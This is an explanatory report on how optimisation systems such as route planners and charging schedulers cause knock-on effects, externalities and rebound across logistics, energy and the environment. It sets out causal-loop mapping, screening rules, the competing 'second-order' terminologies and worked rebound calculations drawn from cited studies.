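# How AI optimisation in one domain affects others: logistics, energy, the environment, and how to anticipate the effects

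## What AI optimisation is and how its effects reach other domains

AI optimisation means using a computer system to find the decision that scores best on a stated measure from a very large number of possible decisions. Delivery companies use it to plan routes, grid operators to schedule power stations, and oil companies to decide where and how to drill. The effects usually spread beyond what the operator intended. A plan that makes delivery cheaper changes how much people order, and a charging schedule that lowers one company's electricity bill changes the load on a cable that the neighbours also use.

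This report uses "AI" loosely. Some of the systems it covers learn from data, such as a model trained on past trips that predicts how long it will take to drive down a given street at eight in the morning. Others are conventional algorithms that follow rules an engineer wrote. Many products combine the two, using a learned forecast in a conventional search for the cheapest plan. An optimiser, in this report, is any system, learned or conventional, that picks the decisions scoring best on a stated objective within stated constraints. The kind of system in each example still matters, because much of the evidence on effects across domains comes from conventional algorithms and automatic controls, and a finding about a timer switch may not apply to a system that learns.

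### The problem in one formula

Take an invented parcel carrier that replaces its diesel vans with electric ones and buys an AI route planner. The planner uses a learned model to forecast travel times and a conventional algorithm to search for the best plan. Every night it solves a problem of this form:

$$\min_{x \in X} f(x)$$

Here *x* stands for the decision variables, the choices the planner makes: which van takes which parcel, in what order, and when each van charges. The objective, *f(x)*, assigns each complete plan a number, in this case the day's cost in wages, electricity and refunds for late parcels. *X* is the set of plans that satisfy the constraints, such as van size, battery range and drivers' legal working hours. The planner searches *X* for the plan with the lowest *f*.

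Before optimisation can start, somebody has to decide what the problem covers. In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) call this first step setting the scope. The scope has limits of subject, time and physical extent, which for the carrier might be its own parcels, one working day and one city. The resulting boundary separates what the objective and constraints count from what they leave out.

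Suppose plan A costs €9,800 a day and plan B costs €9,600, but plan B sends thirty vans past a school gate at half past eight. The planner returns plan B because neither the objective *f* nor the constraints account for the children at the gate. Plan B is the correct solution to the problem as the carrier specified it. The carrier could bring the children inside the boundary by banning vans from that street before nine, which removes plan B from *X*. Or it could add €10 to the objective for every van that passes the gate, which raises plan B to €9,900 and leads the planner to choose plan A.

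Checking the result against the carrier's own accounts will not reveal the omission. Nokhiz and colleagues count evaluation metrics as part of an optimisation problem, and in practice people use them to refine the next version. If the metrics are again cost and punctuality, plan B passes every test.

Operators also choose which goals to optimise and which to treat as constraints, and operators of the same machine choose differently. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a report for the German Informatics Society, cites a waste-robotics specialist who described this choice among customers for learned sorting systems. Some want the highest throughput, with minimum levels for how much recyclable material the plant recovers and how pure it is. Others want to recover the most material. A second specialist added that fast but inaccurate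 sorting lowers the quality of the sorted material, which reduces the environmental benefit of recycling. These are two people's accounts and nobody measured the loss, but they show how a commercial setting inside a plant can affect what happens to the material after it leaves.

### Five ways an effect leaves the domain

Lower cost raises demand. If the planner makes each delivery cheaper and the carrier passes on some of the saving, shops can offer free delivery on smaller orders, and customers place more of them. The extra trips then use up part of the expected saving in fuel and road space, an effect economists call rebound.

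Many systems may also respond to the same signal. The carrier's software starts charging at midnight, when the cheap tariff begins, and so does the software in every bus garage and private driveway on the same tariff. Although each schedule is sensible on its own, the combined charging creates a new peak in electricity demand.

Sometimes an environmental burden only moves from one pollutant or place to another. Electric vans put no exhaust into the street, but the power station that charges them may burn gas in the next county, and their batteries contain mined metals. A carrier that counts only exhaust will record an improvement and miss these other effects.

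Effects also spread through physical infrastructure, such as wires and pipes. For example, forty vans charging at one depot depend on one substation. If a grid disturbance makes the chargers disconnect, the vans are only half-charged in the morning. A pharmacy waiting for the first delivery round then opens without its medicines, even though its only connection to the substation is through the carrier.

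The school gate example belongs to the last group, in which an omitted harm falls on third parties. Parents and children bear the danger and noise of plan B, although they didn't choose it and get none of the €200. This can happen without any change in prices or equipment failure.

One decision can affect other domains through several of these routes. Charging at midnight is at first a crowding problem, but it becomes a physical one if the new peak in demand overloads the substation.

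### Names for the effects

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a decision and is missing from the decision's objective. Nokhiz and colleagues borrow the term from economics because "unintended consequence" doesn't specify who was affected or whether they gained or lost. Their example is an office that assigns employees time slots at the water cooler. The queue gets shorter, but colleagues stop bumping into each other and chatting, so the company loses some of the collaboration that those chats produced.

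The water cooler example also shows that harm to a company's own employees can be an externality, because they are "outside" if nobody included their interests in the problem. The same applies to the carrier's drivers. The constraints only cap their hours, so a plan with forty flights of stairs scores exactly as well as one with none if both take the same time.

Nokhiz and colleagues trace such omissions to ignorance, error and a preference for short-term goals. A carrier needs better information if it didn't know about the school, and a different incentive if it knew but left it out.

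Four other words describe where an effect sits.

The footprint is the energy, water and materials that the AI system itself uses. For the carrier, it covers the manufacture, operation and disposal of the computers that train and run the planner, but not the vans or their electricity.

An intended effect is the change the operator wanted, here fewer kilometres and lower cost per parcel, but it can still be harmful. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues, 2026) points out that damaging industries can gain efficiency just as beneficial ones can, and gives AI for fossil fuel exploration as an example. In that case, the system may do exactly what its owner asked, and the environmental harm results from its success.

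A knock-on effect is any effect of an optimised decision outside the quantity or domain being optimised. Many, but not all, are externalities. If the heavier electric vans wear out their tyres faster, and the planner's objective doesn't include tyres, the extra tyre cost is a knock-on effect but not an externality, because the carrier pays it. The tyre dust that the neighbours breathe is both a knock-on effect and an externality.

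A cascade is a chain in which a failure or abrupt change in one system triggers another in the next, as with the substation, the chargers, the vans and the pharmacy. Growth in parcel numbers is not a cascade, however large, because it is gradual and nothing breaks.

Keeping these apart prevents the common accounting mistake of subtracting only the footprint from the application's savings. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) defines the net effect more fully, as what the application genuinely avoids, minus the footprint over the system's life cycle, minus any rebound or leakage that the system induces. Leakage means a burden that turns up somewhere else. The footprint is usually the easiest of these to measure. What the application genuinely avoids is much harder to measure, because it depends on a guess about what the carrier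 would have done without the planner.

### The trouble with "second-order"

Many people would call all of this "second-order effects", which causes confusion because environmental accounting normally uses "first-order" to mean the footprint. Kunkel and colleagues follow that usage, with "second-order" for what the application changes and "third-order" for system-wide shifts such as rebound.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications standards, has a similar scheme in Recommendation L.1480, its method for estimating how digital technology changes emissions in other sectors. *An introduction to Recommendation ITU-T L.1480* (Bergmark, 2023) explains that the method classifies all effects that work through consumption patterns, lifestyles and values as "higher-order" effects. The method also includes a "net second-order effect", which is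 the effect of using the technology minus the technology's own emissions. The revised version (ITU, 2025) keeps both terms.

In general usage, a second-order effect is a consequence of a consequence. The European Commission's *Futures Wheel*, a worksheet for group brainstorming, starts from an event and asks what it would trigger, then what each of those impacts would trigger. The British government's version, *Futures Wheels* (2024), assigns each ring of consequences to a period, starting with the first year, followed by two to five years, and then five to fifteen years and beyond. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) uses the terms differently, to number kinds of rebound. There, "first-order" means growth in the cheaper service, "second-order" means spending the saved money or time on something else, and "third-order" means adjustment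 across the whole economy.

Applied to the parcel carrier, the schemes give these labels:

| Scheme | Electricity used to run the planner | Kilometres saved by shorter routes | Extra parcels ordered because delivery is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunkel and colleagues | First-order | Second-order | Third-order |
| Bergmark, on L.1480 | First-order | Second-order | Higher-order |
| European Commission, with the planner's adoption as the starting event | First-order | First-order | Second-order |
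| *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* | Not numbered | Not numbered | First-order |

So the same extra parcel can be called a first-, second-, third- or higher-order effect. If the carrier says it has assessed its second-order effects, a reader used to the general meaning will assume that it looked at growth in demand, but under L.1480 it may have counted only the shorter routes. Bergmark's overview lists three depths of assessment, and only the most thorough requires an estimate of higher-order effects; the lighter ones stop at identifying them.

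Descriptive names avoid the clash. *Aligning artificial intelligence with climate change mitigation* divides the effects of machine learning on emissions into compute-related impacts, immediate impacts of applying it, and system-level impacts. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) extends that division from greenhouse gases to other environmental impacts. The plainer terms "footprint" and "knock-on effect" also avoid the clash.

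### When knock-on effects become a systemic risk

Thirty vans at a school gate are a local problem, but cheap same-day delivery across a whole country, with the warehouses, roads and shopping habits that grow up around it, is a larger problem and harder to reverse. Schön and colleagues try to define this larger kind of problem, describing the systemic environmental risks of AI as "emergent, cross-sector harms to climate, biodiversity, freshwater, and broader socioecological systems". They say the harms come mainly from building AI into social, economic and physical infrastructure, and only secondarily from the resources AI consumes. Feedbacks spread these harms, which can be out of proportion to their cause, unfairly distributed and possibly irreversible.

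A longer working definition in the same report adds that the risks spread under competitive pressure and weak governance, and that the impacts are hard to attribute. This last point makes the definition awkward to use as a test. If a harm counts as systemic partly because nobody can trace it to a particular system, then failing to trace it proves very little either way. The definition is more useful for deciding where to look for such harms.

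The definition is also narrower than the subject of optimisation. Schön and colleagues concentrate on large systems based on deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's language models, but a conventional charging timer can help to create a midnight peak without any machine learning. They also set out to describe risks, so their definition excludes benefits to third parties, although these are externalities too.

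Schön and colleagues acknowledge that this work is at an early stage, with no established definition of the field and uncertain quantification. Their evidence comes from a narrative literature review without a systematic protocol and six interviews, two each on agriculture, oil and gas, and waste management. They present the interviews as illustrations that cannot show how common any effect is. Some of the examples are hypothetical, such as a cost-minimising supply-chain system that might choose a carbon-intensive shipping route over rail. The mechanism is plausible, but a hypothetical example cannot show how often it occurs or how much carbon is involved.

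## Setting the boundary and mapping the links

The carrier's planner has a boundary, even if nobody chose it deliberately. The first step in anticipating the planner's effects is to work out what lies outside that boundary and how the planner's decisions affect it. An analyst can do this with pen and paper by listing what the planner changes, listing who else depends on each of those things, drawing the links with a direction and a delay, marking the feedback loops, and deciding which links need quantifying.

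### What changes, and who else depends on it

An optimiser can change the volume, timing, location and price of an activity, and the resource it uses. For the parcel carrier, the volume is the number of parcels and van-kilometres. Its vans charge at midnight, deliver at half past eight, and use particular streets, kerbs and depots. The price is what shops and customers pay for delivery, and the resource has switched from diesel to electricity.

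The next step is to list who else relies on each item. Buses, cyclists and disabled drivers use the kerb. A bakery supplied by the same substation as the depot heats its ovens in the small hours. People sleep in the homes around the warehouse.

Nokhiz and colleagues separate internal stakeholders, who set the objective and constraints, from external ones, who feel the effects without a say. In their example of an aggressive sales campaign, the external group includes competitors, who are easy to forget because the campaign is meant to beat them. The carrier's competitors include a rival firm circling for the same loading bay and a corner shop that loses customers to free delivery.

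Ready-made questions help with the less obvious entries. Kunkel and colleagues recommend the Sustainability Awareness Framework, a set of questions for software developers, including how a system changes its users' behaviour over time and at scale. Asking this about the carrier might reveal that customers with free next-day delivery stop saving up their purchases for one order.

The analyst notes beside each item whether the planner's objective or constraints count it. The planner counts some items only in part. For example, it forecasts traffic because slow streets add to the carrier's wage bill, but it leaves out the delay that the carrier's vans cause to everyone behind them.

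### Drawing the links

A causal loop diagram is a standard way to draw these links. It joins quantities with arrows, each marked plus or minus. An arrow from A to B gets a plus if a rise in A, with everything else held constant, makes B higher than it would otherwise have been, and a minus if it makes B lower. In calculus terms, the sign is that of ∂B/∂A. The comparison with what would otherwise have happened matters for quantities that accumulate. If a city builds fewer warehouses this year than last year, its total still rises, but by less than it would have at last year's rate.

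A double stroke across an arrow marks a delay. Arrows that lead back to their starting point form a loop, and multiplying the signs around the loop gives its type. If the product is positive, the loop is reinforcing and pushes a change further in the same direction, and if it is negative, the loop is balancing and counteracts the change.

Here is a small map for the carrier. The sign in front of each quantity belongs to the arrow that leads to it. The delays are invented, and a real carrier would have to check both the delays and the signs.

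| Part of the map | Links | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter routes | use of the planner → (−) kilometres per parcel → (+) van-kilometres | Same day |
| Cheaper routes | use of the planner → (−) kilometres per parcel → (+) cost per parcel | Same day |
| Customer demand | cost per parcel → (+) delivery price → (−) orders | Months, until prices change |
| Fuller rounds | orders → (+) parcels per stop → (−) cost per parcel | Same day |
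| Road | orders → (+) van-kilometres → (+) traffic delay → (+) cost per parcel | Same day |
| Kerb | orders → (+) time vans stand at the kerb → (+) traffic delay → (+) cost per parcel | Same day |
| Warehouse neighbourhood | orders → (+) night lorries → (+) council limits on warehouse hours → (+) cost per parcel | Years, until the council acts |
| Local electricity network | orders → (+) van-kilometres → (+) midnight charging → (−) spare capacity at the substation → (−) cost per parcel | Years, until a bigger connection arrives |

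The last five rows each lead from orders to cost per parcel, and the customer demand row leads from cost back to orders, so the map has five loops. The "fuller rounds" loop contains two minus signs and is therefore reinforcing. More orders mean more parcels per stop, which lowers the cost per parcel and brings in more orders. The road, kerb and warehouse loops contain one minus sign each and the electricity loop contains three, so all four are balancing. In each, growth in orders eventually raises the cost per parcel, which slows further growth.

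The planner also affects van-kilometres in two opposite ways. Shorter routes reduce them, while cheaper parcels increase them by raising orders. The signs on the links don't show which effect is larger. Suppose the carrier delivers 10,000 parcels a day at half a kilometre each, which makes 5,000 van-kilometres. If the planner cuts the distance per parcel by 10%, to 0.45 kilometres, the total falls to 4,500. But if orders also grow by just over 11%, to 11,111 parcels, the total returns to 5,000. The carrier therefore needs to estimate how strongly orders respond to price.

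Because of the delays, a six-month pilot would record the shorter routes and perhaps some extra orders, but it would end long before the council restricted the warehouse's hours or the grid company refused a bigger connection. By the time either happened, the carrier might have signed a ten-year lease on the building.

Some arrows in the diagram never lead back to the carrier. Vans standing at the kerb delay buses at no cost to the carrier. When the depot uses up the substation's spare capacity, a family down the road may wait longer for permission to install a heat pump, and the carrier won't hear about it. No loop corrects these effects, because they fall on other people. An analyst who kept only the loops would delete most of the externalities. Even the warehouse loop depends on residents who can get the council to act. In a neighbourhood with less influence, that arrow is missing and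 the lorries keep coming.

### Which links to follow

Any of these links could lead to more links. A workable screening rule is to follow a link further if the optimiser controls a large share of the flow, the response is strong, or the system is close to a threshold.

The share depends on where the analyst measures it. Forty vans charging at 11 kilowatts each draw 440 kilowatts. That is negligible on a national grid carrying 30 million kilowatts, but it is 44% of the capacity of a substation that can supply 1,000 kilowatts, so the link to the substation deserves attention. Similarly, forty vans are 0.2% of the traffic on a ring road that carries 20,000 vehicles a day, but they could occupy a street's only loading bay for most of the morning. The share should also include everyone else whose software behaves in the same way. If every carrier in the city buys this planner, the analyst should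 put the ring road back on the list.

A response is strong when a small change in one quantity produces a proportionally large change in the next. For example, customers respond strongly if they order 2% more when the price drops by 1%. If they order only 0.1% more, the analyst can note the link without studying it further.

Thresholds need a separate test because even a small share can matter near a limit. If the bakery and the other neighbours already draw 620 kilowatts at midnight, the depot raises the total to 1,060 and overloads the substation. If other demand were only 200 kilowatts, the same vans would not overload it.

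A local limit can affect people far outside the original decision, as it did in West London. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* describes a London Assembly report on the area, where data centres had clustered along the M4 motorway. From 2022, some housing developers heard that they might wait until 2037 for an electricity connection. Grid companies allocated capacity first come, first served, so large early customers could hold up later ones. The data centres were only part of the cause, because population growth and electrification also added to demand. Data centres also use far more power than a van depot, and the case didn't involve an optimiser's decisions. It still supports looking at local capacity, because a country can have enough electricity but be unable to deliver it to one district.

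On the carrier's map, the rule selects the response of orders to price, the time vans spend at the kerb, and the load on the substation. It also selects the night lorries, since nearly all the lorries on that street are the carrier's and they are easy to count. Traffic on the ring road can stay on the map as an arrow without a number. The rule has no tested cut-off values, so the analyst has to choose the cut-offs and should write them down before seeing which links they exclude.

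### What three published schemes add

The division into computing, application and system-level effects is the simplest to use. On this map, the application level covers the shorter routes, the system level covers the extra orders, and the computing level covers the servers that run the planner. The table above omits those servers, so the scheme is a useful check on the footprint. The original version covers only greenhouse gases, so an analyst could fill in all three levels without considering late buses or the bakery.

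*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* offers a wider version that can also include noise and lost sleep. For transport, it recommends assessing induced travel and shifts between modes along with emissions. This version still only classifies effects. It doesn't record whether one effect increases or reduces another, or how long that takes, so it wouldn't show that fuller rounds could encourage growth within months, while limits on the warehouse and the substation might take years to restrain it.

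Of the 523 environmental studies in the same review, 58% deal with the application level and only 11% with systemic effects. The reviewers judged the overall verdict on AI's impact to be positive in 92% of the application-level studies, against 53% of the systemic ones. The two groups mostly examined different systems, and many application-level studies were about tools designed to help the environment. The gap is a good reason to distrust an assessment that considers only the shorter routes, but it can't show that a wider boundary would reverse the verdict on this planner.

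Quantifying system-level effects usually means modelling at a much larger scale. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses the same three categories in a model of the climate and the economy. It represents application effects as a fall in the carbon intensity of the whole economy, and it uses economy-wide emissions to stand for system-level effects, about which it says little is known. That may suit climate policy, but a model at this scale does not represent individual loading bays.

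The three levels in the German Informatics Society's report are structural conditions, amplification mechanisms and impacts. Schön and colleagues list concentrated power, weak governance, market pressure and technical opacity as structural conditions, and these help to explain why the carrier drew its boundary where it did. They quote a waste-robotics specialist who said that some customers compare the cost of a learned sorting system with that of human labour and go ahead if the system pays for itself within about two years. A carrier that applied the same test would have little reason to map an effect that takes five years to appear. This is one person's account of another industry, but it suggests asking what deadline the sponsor is working to.

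The report's amplification mechanisms match several parts of the map. Its example of rebound is almost identical to the carrier's demand loop. The report also distinguishes path dependency from infrastructure integration. In path dependency, past choices make alternatives harder to adopt, as when a warehouse built beside a motorway makes a later switch to rail expensive. In infrastructure integration, close connections let a local failure spread, as with the depot's reliance on a single substation.

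This framework is weaker at describing what slows growth. Its middle level consists of things that make harm worse, so the carrier's four balancing loops have no obvious place in it. The framework would probably also leave out the late buses, because the impacts it covers are mainly environmental.

The framework of Nokhiz and colleagues starts from people and is the most likely of the three to include the bus passengers. In its six steps, the analyst states the original optimisation problem, identifies everyone affected and labels each effect as a benefit or a drawback, finds out why the effect was omitted, decides how to quantify it, considers feedback, and chooses which of four layers should deal with it. The physical layer covers resources and direct operations, the regulatory layer covers rules and charges, the supervisory layer covers monitoring and quick adjustment, and the strategic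 layer covers long-term plans. The kerb might belong in the regulatory layer, the midnight load in the supervisory layer and the warehouse lease in the strategic layer. The framework also supplies penalty formulas for adding an effect to the objective, which are relevant at the redesign stage.

The order of the steps can leave affected people off the list. In step two, the analyst lists the people affected, but doesn't examine interconnections until step five. The family waiting for a heat pump can be identified only after someone has traced the links from orders to van-kilometres to charging to spare capacity. Returning to the list after mapping the links would fix this, and the framework does call for periodic revision.

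For the carrier, the stakeholder scheme is the best starting point, and the computing level is a quick check for what is missing. The structural conditions are most useful to an outsider who is judging somebody else's map and needs to know why certain links aren't there.

### How maps go wrong

A map of links can grow until it is too large to use. Parcels need cardboard, cardboard needs pulp, and pulp needs forests. Schön and colleagues run into the same problem with their structural conditions. They describe a cycle in which concentrated power weakens governance, weak governance leaves the market to set the rules, market pressure rewards secrecy, and secrecy protects the powerful, and they add that many more such paths could be drawn. The screening rule is meant to stop the map from growing this way. The carrier buys a tiny share of the world's cardboard, so the analyst can cut the link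 there. The analyst should record the cut and the reason for it so that others can dispute it.

Other maps stop growing at a point that suits their makers. A consultant paid by the carrier might draw the arrow from the planner to shorter routes, with a number on it, but leave out the one from price to orders because "the data aren't available". Such a map can mislead even if each arrow on it is correct. The research literature has a similar gap. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* found no application-level study that explicitly assessed whether AI reinforces emissions-intensive sectors such as fossil fuels. A simple defence is to require, for every benefit on the map, a search for a path that pushes the same quantity the other way. The 11% calculation above came from such a search.

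Omissions are hardest to spot when they concern people nobody asked. Nokhiz and colleagues admit that finding all the stakeholders and their goals "remains a challenge", and that their framework gives structure to the task but not a full method. In their office water cooler example, they take the employees' wishes from published studies. That is reasonable for an illustration, but a company that did the same would be guessing at the wishes of people it could easily ask. Participatory methods are also underrepresented in the research on AI and well-being, according to the same review of the literature. The carrier would probably improve its map more by spending an hour at the school gate and talking to a bus driver than by working on it in the office for another week.

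### Whether such maps predict anything

The evidence here is thin. The water cooler framework comes from a position paper that works through three hypothetical examples. The German report illustrates its levels with six interviews, and the computing, application and system-level division is a classification. None of these publications compares a map drawn before deployment with what happened afterwards, so none shows how often the arrows were right. More broadly, Schön and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, say that current methods can't reliably predict how AI systems will interact with complex environmental systems.

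Even if every arrow is correct, a causal loop diagram does not show how large each effect is, so the carrier cannot use it to determine which of two opposing paths is stronger. An arrow's sign can also change with conditions. Extra orders lower the cost per delivery while the vans have room, but once the vans are full, the next order may require another van and driver.

The map is safer to use as a list of things to check than as a forecast. The carrier can still make it testable by dating it and writing beside each important arrow the expected sign and delay, and the observation that would prove the arrow wrong. For example, if orders haven't changed a year after the price cut, the map overstated the cut's effect on demand. If the council acts within three months, the map was wrong to assume a delay of years, and any plan that relied on that delay was wrong too.

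## Estimating how much activity grows when it becomes cheaper

The carrier's map doesn't show whether extra orders will cancel the kilometres saved by shorter routes. To find out, the analyst has to estimate the rebound as a share of the expected saving.

The idea dates from 1865, when the economist William Stanley Jevons observed in *The Coal Question* that industry burned more coal as it learned to use coal more efficiently. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) applies his observation to the computers that run AI and the industries that use it.

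*The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) distinguishes direct from indirect rebound. Direct rebound is growth in demand for the service that became more efficient. Indirect rebound comes from changes in demand for other things, such as when a shop uses its savings on delivery to buy a bigger freezer. Economy-wide rebound is the percentage of the expected energy saving lost to both effects. If a planner is expected to save 10,000 litres of fuel but saves only 6,000, the rebound is 40%. If fuel use rises by 500 litres instead, the rebound is 105%, which is called backfire.

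### Calculating the direct effect

A hypothetical haulage firm makes 1,000 long-distance deliveries a month. Each delivery burns 100 litres of diesel and costs the customer €500, of which €150 pays for fuel, €250 for the driver and lorry, and €100 for everything else.

Let *s* be the fraction by which fuel use per delivery falls, and let *f* be the share of the price made up of costs that also fall by *s*. The price elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage change in orders when the price rises by 1%. It is negative because customers order less when the price rises.

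If the firm passes on the whole saving, the price drops to (1 − *fs*) of its old level. With a constant elasticity, orders then change to (1 − *fs*)<sup>*e*</sup> times their old number. Each order needs only (1 − *s*) as much fuel as before, so

$$\frac{\text{new fuel use}}{\text{old fuel use}} = (1-s)(1-fs)^{e}$$

The expected saving is *s*, and the actual saving is one minus this ratio, which gives

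$$\text{rebound} = 1 - \frac{1-(1-s)(1-fs)^{e}}{s}$$

Suppose first that the firm buys better engines, which cut fuel per delivery by 10%. Only the fuel bill changes, so *f* is 0.3. The firm saves €15 per delivery and lowers its price by 3%, to €485. With an elasticity of −1, orders rise to about 1,031 a month. The lorries used 100,000 litres before, and the firm expected them to use 90,000, but they burn about 92,800, so the rebound is about 28%.

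Now suppose it keeps the old engines and buys a route planner that cuts the distance and time per delivery by 10%. Each delivery needs less fuel and fewer hours from drivers and lorries, so *f* is 0.8. The saving is €40 per delivery, the price drops to €460, and orders rise to about 1,087. Fuel use is about 97,800 litres, and the rebound is about 78%.

So two technologies with the same fuel saving per delivery can have very different effects on total fuel use. A better engine reduces only the fuel cost of a delivery, while the planner reduces nearly all of the delivery's costs. If the elasticity is −1.5, the planner raises total fuel use by about 2%.

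| Elasticity of demand | Rebound with better engines (*f* = 0.3) | Rebound with a route planner (*f* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 14% | 38% |
| −1 | 28% | 78% |
| −1.5 | 42% | 120% |

For small savings, the rebound is roughly *f* multiplied by the size of the elasticity. By the same formula, backfire starts at an elasticity of about −1.26 for the planner and about −3.5 for the engine.

The difference is even larger for the parcel carrier, because fuel or electricity is a much smaller part of the cost of carrying a parcel across town. Suppose electricity makes up 2% of the carrier's price, and drivers and vans another 60%. With an elasticity of −1, the rebound would be about 2% for motors that use 10% less electricity, and about 60% for a planner that cuts electricity, driving time and van time by 10% each.

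### What the formula leaves out

The assumption that firms pass on their full saving to customers is the easiest to dispute. A firm with few competitors may keep the saving as profit, and a firm on a two-year contract may have no reason to cut its price until the contract ends. If the haulier passes on only half of the saving, its price falls by 4%, and the planner's rebound drops from 78% to about 38%. But somebody will spend or invest the retained profit, which also uses energy.

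The formula also assumes that an extra delivery needs as much fuel as an average one. This overstates the rebound if the extra goods travel in lorries that would otherwise have left half empty. If each additional order needed only half the average fuel, the rebound from the planner would be about 39%. The formula can also understate the rebound if cheap delivery leads shops to replace one full load with several small urgent ones.

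A planner may make deliveries faster or more punctual as well as cheaper. Customers who order more because the lorry now arrives within a one-hour slot are responding to quality, which a price elasticity doesn't capture. Demand also takes time to adjust. A shop can order more often next week, but closing its stockroom and relying on daily deliveries may take years, so a response measured over three months can miss much of the growth.

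Customers may also spend the money they save on delivery on other things that use energy. With an elasticity of −1, the haulier's customers still spend €500,000 a month on delivery, so they have no extra money for other purchases. With an elasticity of −0.5, they save about €20,400 a month. If each euro they spend elsewhere uses as much energy as a tenth of a litre of diesel, this indirect effect cancels about 2,000 litres of the fuel saving and raises the total rebound from 38% to about 59%. An analyst who counts only the direct effect can therefore underestimate the rebound in an inelastic market.

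### Finding an elasticity

Everything in the table depends on *e*, which the haulier can't look up in its accounts. Researchers often infer direct rebound from how people respond to fuel prices. *Are Chinese transport policies effective?* (2016) does this for passenger travel on Chinese roads between 1986 and 2014. It uses the elasticity of vehicle-kilometres with respect to fuel price as a stand-in for the response to fuel efficiency, because price and efficiency both change the cost of driving a kilometre. If people drive 0.3% further when fuel becomes 1% cheaper, this method gives a rebound of 30%.

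An estimate based on fuel prices works tolerably for an engine but not for a planner. If fuel gets 10% cheaper, the invented haulier saves €15 per delivery, the same as with the better engine, but the planner saves it €40. Applying the 30% from fuel prices to the planner would therefore miss more than half of the rebound. It is better to estimate how orders respond to the whole delivery price and then multiply that response by the planner's own *f*.

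*Evaluating congestion pricing schemes using agent-based passenger and freight microsimulation* (2023) reviews earlier work on road charges, which researchers have studied much less for freight than for passenger traffic. That work suggests that freight demand responds less to price. One of the few models to quantify both kinds of traffic together used a road network with just two origins and one destination. Another study in the review concluded that shippers and carriers jointly choose the mode of transport and the delivery time, so a charge aimed at carriers alone may not have the intended effect. Similarly, cheaper routes for a carrier may not lead to more deliveries, because a shop has no reason to order more unless the price it pays changes.

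A weak response is plausible because nobody wants freight for its own sake. Suppose a lorry carries goods that sell for €10,000, including €500 for delivery. An 8% cut in the delivery price makes the goods 0.4% cheaper, which few shoppers would notice. However, a response to road charges doesn't show how much freight would grow over ten years of cheaper haulage. In that time, factories can choose more distant suppliers, and shippers can move goods from rail to road.

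*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about transport. It models how US energy use would change if AI took over or assisted all the work that current systems could plausibly affect. The model links scores for each occupation's exposure to language models with surveys of energy use in commercial buildings, manufacturing and commercial transport. It then combines assumed efficiency gains with assumed growth in activity, drawing both 10,000 times from ranges based on earlier research.

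In the median result, commercial transport uses 1.12 quadrillion British thermal units more energy a year, an increase of about 11%. In 90% of the draws, the increase lies between 0.40 and 2.02 quadrillion. Manufacturing also uses more energy, but commercial buildings use slightly less. He and colleagues attribute the difference to saturation, since a company doesn't usually rent more offices when heating gets cheaper.

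Their central calculation has the same form as the haulier's, with growth in activity entered directly in place of a price and an elasticity. If energy per unit of activity falls by η, total use breaks even when activity grows by

$$\varepsilon^{*}=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

With a 10% saving, that is growth of 11.1%, the figure at which extra orders cancelled the carrier's shorter routes.

The increase in transport energy use depends heavily on what He and colleagues assume about demand. For transport, they multiply a basic demand response by between 1.5 and 2.5. At the model's central values, energy use rises once this multiplier exceeds about 0.8. The whole range is above that threshold, so it is unsurprising that over 99% of the draws show an increase. He and colleagues say that these percentages are not empirical probabilities.

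He and colleagues support the high multiplier with a long-run estimate of about 32% rebound for road transport, and with projections of up to 60% more vehicle-miles from autonomous services. The 32% figure isn't specific to freight, and a rebound of that size would still leave about two-thirds of the saving. It also shouldn't be entered in the model as 32% more activity, because with a 10% efficiency gain, a 32% rebound means activity grows by only 3.6%. When they convert the published rebound figures in this stricter way, the total increase across all three sectors halves, from 2.16 to 1.08 quadrillion British thermal units, although each sector still moves in the same direction.

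The transport estimate may still be right, but it is a scenario and should not be treated as a measured freight rebound. He and colleagues note that AI-specific rebound estimates do not yet exist for the sectors they studied. It would be reasonable for a planner like the haulier's to try elasticities from −0.5 to −1.5 and report all the results, even though they range from a useful saving to a small increase. If only the favourable end of that range justifies the purchase, the buyer should know before signing.

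### What route planners save

The saving per delivery, *s*, also needs evidence. For AI-assisted truck routing, He and colleagues use a figure of 8–10% from ORION, the route planner of the American parcel company UPS, although ORION's core is a conventional optimisation algorithm. They take the figure from an earlier publication and don't test it against UPS's records. Even if it is accurate, it measures how much shorter the route is for a given set of parcels, not how many more parcels UPS carried because its costs fell.

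Simulations can produce larger savings. *Who Wins the Energy Race?* (Tundys and Wiśniewski, 2026) cites a simulated e-commerce supply chain in which AI and a digital twin (a computer replica of the operation) reduced energy use by 19.7% and emissions by 14.3%. The simulated system covered demand forecasting as well as operations, so the whole saving can't be attributed to route planning. Tundys and Wiśniewski say that empirical studies of how AI tools affect energy efficiency in supply chains remain limited.

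A persuasive audit would report fuel per delivery and total deliveries separately, and estimate what both would have been without the planner. A company that publishes only fuel per delivery has measured *s* but hasn't shown whether there was any rebound.

### Ride-hailing as a measured comparison

Ride-hailing is a rare case in which researchers have measured how much travel grew after software made a transport service easier to buy. Apps such as Uber match drivers with passengers using both learned forecasts and conventional dispatch rules. The transport analyst Bruce Schaller, cited by He et al., measured a 50–150% increase in vehicle-miles. To keep total energy use from rising, energy use per mile would have to fall by a third at 50% growth and by 60% at 150% growth.

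Growth on that scale would more than cancel the haulier's 10% saving, but there are good reasons not to expect it in freight. Ride-hailing can attract people who would otherwise take a bus or walk, while a pallet of tinned tomatoes was probably going by lorry already. Ride-hailing drivers also travel empty between passengers. The apps made rides more convenient as well as changing the price, because people could summon a car from their phone and follow its approach on a map. He and colleagues acknowledge that they are extending estimates for a single kind of passenger transport to a sector that includes road, rail, water and air freight.

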